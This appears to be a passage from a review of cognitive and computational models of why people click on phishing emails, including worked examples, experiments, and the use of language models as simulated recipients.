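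The switching and mixing assumptions can produce the same click rate, but reading times might distinguish them. Suppose a routine approval takes 5 seconds and a careful one takes 40. Switching should produce clusters of times around 5 and 40 seconds, while mixing should produce many times in between. The researcher also needs data on several emails per person, because an office where 15 per cent of staff always click from routine has the same average click rate as one where everyone does so 15 per cent of the time.

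### Four ways of deciding

Embrey and Kaivanto (2022), in *Many phish in the C*, proposed a switching model. They call a way of deciding a "choice criterion", and their coexisting-choice-criteria model gives every reader four:

- **Deliberate:** she weighs the possible outcomes consistently and updates her beliefs correctly as she reads.
- **Loss-sensitive:** she still weighs outcomes, but with the biases that behavioural economists have documented, such as giving losses more weight than equal gains. (Embrey and Kaivanto call this criterion "behavioral".)
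- **Impulsive:** a strong emotion, such as fear or greed, displaces her reasoning and she clicks.
- **Routine:** she clicks out of habit.

Each email triggers one of the four, with a probability that depends on the reader, her situation and the message. The table gives Embrey and Kaivanto's ratings of each criterion from the attacker's side. They based the ratings on the phishing literature and did not estimate them from data.

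| Way of deciding | Effort for the attacker | Chance of a click | Chance of triggering it as an outsider | Chance with inside information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | Low | Negligible | High | High |
| Loss-sensitive | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Impulsive | Low | Certain | Low | Low |
| Routine | High | Certain | Low | High |

To calculate the chance of triggering each one, they first score how well the email matches it:

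*match = baseline tendency + (susceptibility to each cue × emphasis on that cue, summed over the cues)*

*weight = match for one way of deciding ÷ total match for all four*

The baseline and the susceptibilities are properties of the reader, and the attacker chooses what the email emphasises. An email can emphasise only so much, so one that stresses a special offer has less room to imitate an ordinary invoice.

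Embrey and Kaivanto note that a stressed, distracted or hungry reader is less likely to deliberate, but they leave such situational factors out of these formulas to focus on the contest between attacker and reader. A model of a motivated tactician has to include them, for example by letting a time limit, a memory task or an upcoming audit change the baselines.

The four criteria also do not clearly cover heuristic processing, which, unlike habit, involves a judgement. The model allows extra criteria, and Embrey and Kaivanto suggest that a checklist could become a fifth. A modeller could add reliance on a cue in the same way.

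### Why a purely rational reader is not enough

A purely rational reader is the special case in which the deliberate weight is always 1. Embrey and Kaivanto argue that this case cannot explain phishing's success. A purely rational reader's decision would depend on the benefit of opening a genuine email, the loss from discarding one, the loss from opening a malicious email and the benefit of discarding one. An attacker has little control over any of these payoffs. Yet attackers do better when they invoke authority or mention what other people have done, neither of which changes the payoffs.

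This argument leaves out the worker's beliefs, which a good forgery can change. Suppose she gains $10 by opening a genuine email instead of discarding it, and loses $990 by opening a fraudulent one. She should open an email whenever the chance of fraud is below 1 per cent. If she correctly puts that chance at 0.5 per cent, she opens it, so a rational worker would fall for one such email in 200.

They would not respond to pressure or flattery that gives no evidence of who sent the email. Nor would they miss a fraud at their desks that they would easily have recognised if asked to look for it. The other three criteria can explain why people do both.

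### A worked example

Once the model has weights and click rates, the prediction is a simple sum:

*P(click) = sum of (weight × click rate) over the four ways of deciding*

The figures below are invented. The first column gives the worker's weights when she reads an ordinary phishing email, and the second gives them when the email threatens to lock her account. The threat moves 0.20 of the weight from deliberate to impulsive.

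| Way of deciding | Click rate | Weight, ordinary email | Contribution | Weight, threatening email | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate | 0.04 | 0.55 | 0.022 | 0.35 | 0.014 |
| Loss-sensitive | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Impulsive | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.070 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| Routine | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.090 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| **Total** | | **1.00** | **0.202** | **1.00** | **0.334** |

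Her chance of clicking rises from 20.2 to 33.4 per cent, although she is still as good at spotting fraud when she deliberates. With the ordinary email, impulsive and routine responses have a quarter of the weight but produce about four-fifths of the clicks.

A course that halved her deliberate click rate, from 0.04 to 0.02, would therefore lower the total only to 19.1 per cent. Moving 0.10 of the weight from routine to deliberate would lower it to 14.6 per cent.

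The results depend on the assumptions. Embrey and Kaivanto set the impulsive and routine click rates to 1 for simplicity, which would raise the two totals to 29.2 and 48.4 per cent. In their weight formula, a stronger match with one criterion also shrinks the other three weights in proportion, so the extra impulsive weight would come partly from routine clicking, not only from deliberation. Raising the impulsive weight to 0.30 would then give a total of 31.3 per cent.

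A researcher can't estimate these numbers from a single observed click rate, because the model has seven unknowns (three free weights and four click rates) and countless combinations of them give 20.2 per cent. Estimating them requires responses to several types of email and some evidence of how people made each decision.

### Attackers who learn

The weights also depend on what the attacker knows. The model can explain why investigators often find that an attack on an organisation began with someone several steps away from the final target. Suppose a company has 100 employees, five of whom can approve payments, and 2 per cent of people impulsively click on a crude email. The chance that at least one of the five approvers clicks is about 10 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for at least one of the other 95 employees.

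Once inside that person's account, the attacker can read how colleagues write to each other and send an approver a convincing routine request. Click rates from crude simulated attacks are therefore a poor predictor of how approvers will respond to this second email. Embrey and Kaivanto conclude that a company shouldn't judge its training by a single test email, since one email tests only one kind of weakness.

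### An experiment based on the model

Embrey and Kaivanto used the model to design training for 332 students at Lancaster University. They randomly assigned each student to the university's usual course on recognising phishing, a module on interrupting routine responses or a module on interrupting impulsive ones. The students then judged six emails, four of them fake.

Students who took the usual course judged 52.8 per cent of the emails correctly, little better than guessing. The routine module raised this to 62.4 per cent, while the impulse module made no significant difference. Students who took the routine module were also less confident that they would avoid such attacks in real life.

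Most of the improvement came from the genuine emails, which weakens the apparent support for the model. Students who took the routine module judged 64.5 per cent of these correctly, compared with 48.6 per cent after the usual course. Their improvement on fake emails, from 54.9 to 61.4 per cent, was not significant.

The model predicts a different pattern, because a routine reader clicks on everything and so already handles every genuine email correctly. Deliberating should help her catch more fakes, but it can't improve her handling of genuine emails and could worsen it. The test also included only two genuine emails, an e-card and a Facebook notification, so the result may be specific to them.

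A reviewer suggested that all the students might have been deliberating, since they knew they were looking for phishing. Embrey and Kaivanto accept that only a field experiment could settle this. They did not estimate anyone's weights, so their experiment tests training inspired by the model more than the model itself.

### Four alternatives

Other researchers have built models on different mechanisms, which need different data.

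| Model | How a response arises | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Coexisting choice criteria | A message triggers one of four ways of deciding, each with its own click rate | Repeated responses to several types of message, and evidence of how people decided |
| Instance-based learning | The reader recalls similar emails and follows what she concluded about them | The text of the emails and, ideally, each person's history |
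| ACT-R website simulation | A simulated user looks at objects on a page and applies remembered rules | A rule for every step, and people doing the same task for comparison |
| Lens model | The reader adds up weighted cues | Many judgements from each person, on emails with coded cues |
| Persuasion-cue regression | Each cue raises or lowers the expected number of clicks | Click counts for many different phishing emails |

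#### Decisions from remembered cases

In instance-based learning, a reader judges a new email by recalling past ones. Cranford, Singh and colleagues, in *Modeling Phishing Susceptibility as Decisions from Experience*, built such a model in ACT-R, a software framework that simulates human perception, memory and action. Each remembered email has an activation:

*activation = frequency and recency + similarity to the new email + random noise*

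Emails with higher activation influence the judgement more, and a setting called temperature controls how much more. If the only two remembered emails are a genuine one and a phishing one, and the genuine one's activation is 0.35 higher, it gets 59 per cent of the influence at a temperature of 1 and 73 per cent at the temperature of about 0.35 that Cranford and colleagues used.

They compared the model with 298 people who each judged 60 emails. The people received feedback on the middle 40, of which 10, 20 or 30 were phishing. Those who saw more phishing emails in training later detected more of them, but also wrongly flagged more genuine emails. The model reproduced both effects without a rule about caution, because training with more phishing emails gave it more of them to recall. It slightly exaggerated the effect of frequency.

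However, the researchers had changed several settings from the earlier version by Cranford, Lebiere and colleagues (2019), which improved the fit. They lowered the temperature, doubled the penalty for dissimilar emails and turned off forgetting. They also started the model with equal numbers of phishing and genuine emails, because a more realistic mixture made the model classify too many emails as genuine. A close fit after such changes is weaker evidence than a correct prediction made beforehand. Turning off forgetting also fits poorly with a theory in which recent experience should count for more. Cranford and colleagues justify it by pointing out that people bring years of experience with email to the task.

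Working out what people remember of an email is a harder problem. The model in *Modeling Phishing Decision using Instance Based Learning and Natural Language Processing* (Xu, Singh and Rajivan) compared numerical summaries of whole texts, but a reader may remember only that someone wanted a document by Friday. In *Privileged Learning for Instance Representation in Cognitive Models of Phishing Decisions*, Mehrabi and Rajivan (2026) trained a neural network to predict how readers would describe each email, using labels such as "action", "meeting" and "deadline". They then gave the predicted descriptions to 84 simulated readers, each based on one real person's decisions.

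The simulated readers predicted responses with 73 per cent accuracy for held-out emails from the same experiment and 62 per cent for emails from another experiment. Mehrabi and Rajivan also report precision and recall, from which we can estimate how common each response was. If all these figures refer to the same response, always predicting the more common response would have been right about 63 per cent of the time for the first set of emails and 55 per cent for the second. The model did roughly 10 and 7 percentage points better.

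Xu and Rajivan report that instance-based models work particularly well for people who decide quickly and intuitively. Such a model could therefore supply the click rate for quick, intuitive decisions within a larger model that switches between ways of deciding.

#### Looking for a padlock

In *Simulating human detection of phishing websites*, Williams and Li used ACT-R to simulate someone checking a web page for the padlock that browsers display on an encrypted connection. Their simulated novice accepted a padlock anywhere on the page and was right 38 per cent of the time. A more knowledgeable version looked for it in the address bar and was right 64 per cent of the time.

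The simulation makes every step explicit, so a modeller can see whether an error came from looking in the wrong place or forgetting what the padlock meant. But it reduced the web page to a few letters on a screen, with an X for the padlock. Williams and Li write that they could draw no meaningful conclusion about accuracy because they had no human trials of the same task. If 16 of the 20 pages were fake, as they report, calling every page fake would have scored 80 per cent.

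The rule they simulated is also less reliable now. They treated the padlock as a good sign that a page was genuine, but phishing sites can use encrypted connections too.

#### Weighted cues

In the lens model, the least accurate of Molinaro and Bolton's ten students weighted requests for personal information at 0.34, although these barely distinguished phishing emails from genuine ones (0.01). The same student weighted disguised links at −0.05, although these were a useful sign of phishing (0.35). A trainer could use such a profile to decide what to teach that student.

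The correlation between each student's judgements and the model's predictions ranged from 0.65 to 0.92, but a good fit doesn't show that someone reads by adding up cues. Two students sorted every email correctly, so their weights had to match those that best separated the two kinds of email, whatever the students had looked at.

#### Predicting clicks from persuasion

The security team at a large European financial company wanted to know which phishing websites to shut down first, a decision that may not require knowing how any one person thinks. In *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks*, van der Heijden and Allodi (2019) tried to predict how many clicks each phishing email would attract, based on its use of Cialdini's six principles of persuasion.

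They started with more than 80,000 reported emails but could fit the model to only 38 distinct ones, because few had usable click counts. The six principles alone gave an adjusted pseudo-R² of 0.33, a rough measure of improvement over predicting the average. Adding the similarity between the sender's domain and the company's raised it to 0.41. Each extra character of difference between the two domains was associated with about 10 per cent fewer clicks.

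These figures should be treated with caution. The regression assumed that click counts vary no more than random arrivals would. If that were true, the unexplained variation (the residual deviance) would have been about 30, but it was 814, so the conventional significance tests greatly overstate the evidence. When van der Heijden and Allodi re-estimated the full model on resampled data, the 95 per cent interval for every cue included or touched zero. They also didn't know how many people had received each email. They warn of overfitting and advise other organisations to adjust the coefficients before reusing them.

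This model ranks attacks, which may be all a response team needs. An employer can't use it to predict whether a lighter workload would help, because it includes no information about the recipients or their circumstances.

### Language models as email recipients

Researchers can also use a language model to simulate the person reading an email. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Dynamic Networks?*, Miao, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated email among 149 employees of Enron, an American energy company whose internal mail became public through legal proceedings. They gave the language model GPT-4o-mini each employee's job profile, recent mail and history with the sender. The model then had to choose whether to click the link, download the attachment, ignore the email or mark it as phishing.

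The attacker sent all the phishing messages from colleagues' compromised accounts. The simulated employees fell for 22 per cent of them when the attacker chose targets at random and couldn't use past emails, and for 48.5 per cent when the attacker wrote to a frequent contact and could draw on recent correspondence. The figure was 75 per cent when a second compromised account sent supporting messages.

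These numbers come from a simulated office worker who receives an unusual amount of warning. The prompt states that the sender might be compromised and that clicking on a phishing email would leak information. It also asks for "particular care" to avoid phishing and for any red flags. A busy office worker may never consider whether an email is genuine, but the simulated one is prompted to do so every time. It also has no deadline to meet or other task to remember.

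Such a recipient can't represent a distracted one, and the simulation is closer to a laboratory sorting task. In the terms of Embrey and Kaivanto's model, the prompt calls for deliberation every time, so the clicks measure how often an attacker can persuade a warned reader rather than how often someone clicks out of habit.

Removing the warning and telling the language model that it is busy would not be enough, because the model would then write what a busy person might plausibly do, and only human data could show whether its click rate was right. Miao and colleagues also used settings that minimise randomness, so the same prompt should nearly always get the same answer, whereas a person may click one day and not the next.

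In their work on ordinary email, Miao and colleagues found that the simulated employees sent too many messages. They suspect this is a side effect of training language models to be helpful, and they corrected it with a statistical model of when the real employees had sent mail. The phishing study had no human participants and no record of real clicks, so the researchers couldn't correct its click rates against human behaviour.

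Mehrabi and Rajivan's model, also from 2026, uses a neural network only to represent the email and bases its predicted decisions on records of what people did. Its accuracy fell to 62 per cent on new emails, which shows that prediction is difficult even with those records.

Simulated recipients might still be useful for choosing which attacks to study in people. A researcher could check this with emails whose click rates in people are known, such as the password and holiday-policy notices in the hospital trial by Ho and colleagues. A useful simulation should reproduce the wide gap between the two click rates without having seen the results. A more capable language model wouldn't necessarily do better, because it has to reproduce people's mistakes.

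### Tests a model should pass

A model should predict responses to messages that played no part in building it. To test this, the researcher has to hold back whole emails, not just some people's responses to them. Otherwise, the model can succeed by learning which emails most people click on. Predicting how new people will respond is a separate test, which requires holding back all the data from some participants. An employer who wants to predict how a new recruit will respond to new emails needs a model that passes both tests.

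Accuracy is a poor score when clicks are rare. In the Walmart test, 7.22 per cent of employees clicked, so a model that predicted no clicks at all would have been 92.8 per cent accurate. Scoring the predicted probabilities is better, for example with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the prediction and what happened (1 for a click and 0 for none). A model that gave every employee a 7.22 per cent chance of clicking would score 0.067. A model that uses informative data about the message, person or situation should score lower.

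A model with several modes should also predict responses better than a model with one. A fair comparison would be a logistic regression that uses the same inputs but treats all responses as coming from a single process, in which each input multiplies the odds of a click by a fixed amount. The model with more modes will usually fit the original data better because it has more numbers to adjust, so the comparison has to use data that neither model was fitted to.

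In the invented example, the four-mode model and a logistic regression could give different predictions. Suppose the company moves the "approve" button, which halves the routine click rate from 0.60 to 0.30. The overall click rate for the ordinary email falls from 20.2 to 15.7 per cent, a drop of 4.5 points. The threatening email has the same routine weight, so the four-mode model predicts the same drop, from 33.4 to 28.9 per cent. A logistic regression that had estimated the button's effect from the ordinary email would predict a drop to 27.0 per cent. Telling these predictions apart would take many thousands of responses, but the largest workplace trials have had that many participants.

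Finally, it must be possible for results to count against the model. None will if a researcher can call any click impulsive or routine after the event, so she needs separate evidence of the mode. Eye tracking could provide it. In Xu and Rajivan's experiment, students were more likely to respond to an email if their first fixation was longer, their eyes made more jumps and their pupils were smaller. But these measures predicted responses to email in general, and people may read more of a message because they have already decided to reply. A researcher would first have to show that the measures differ between people made to hurry and people made to check.

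She should also fix the click rates in advance. With the rates in the example, no mixture of modes can produce a total above 70 per cent, yet 82 per cent of participants fell for Zhuo and colleagues' request for a university login. That result would refute the example's rates if they were meant to describe those participants. The modeller could raise the impulsive click rate to 0.90 and fit the login email well, but she would have to predict the response to a different email before she could call the change an improvement.
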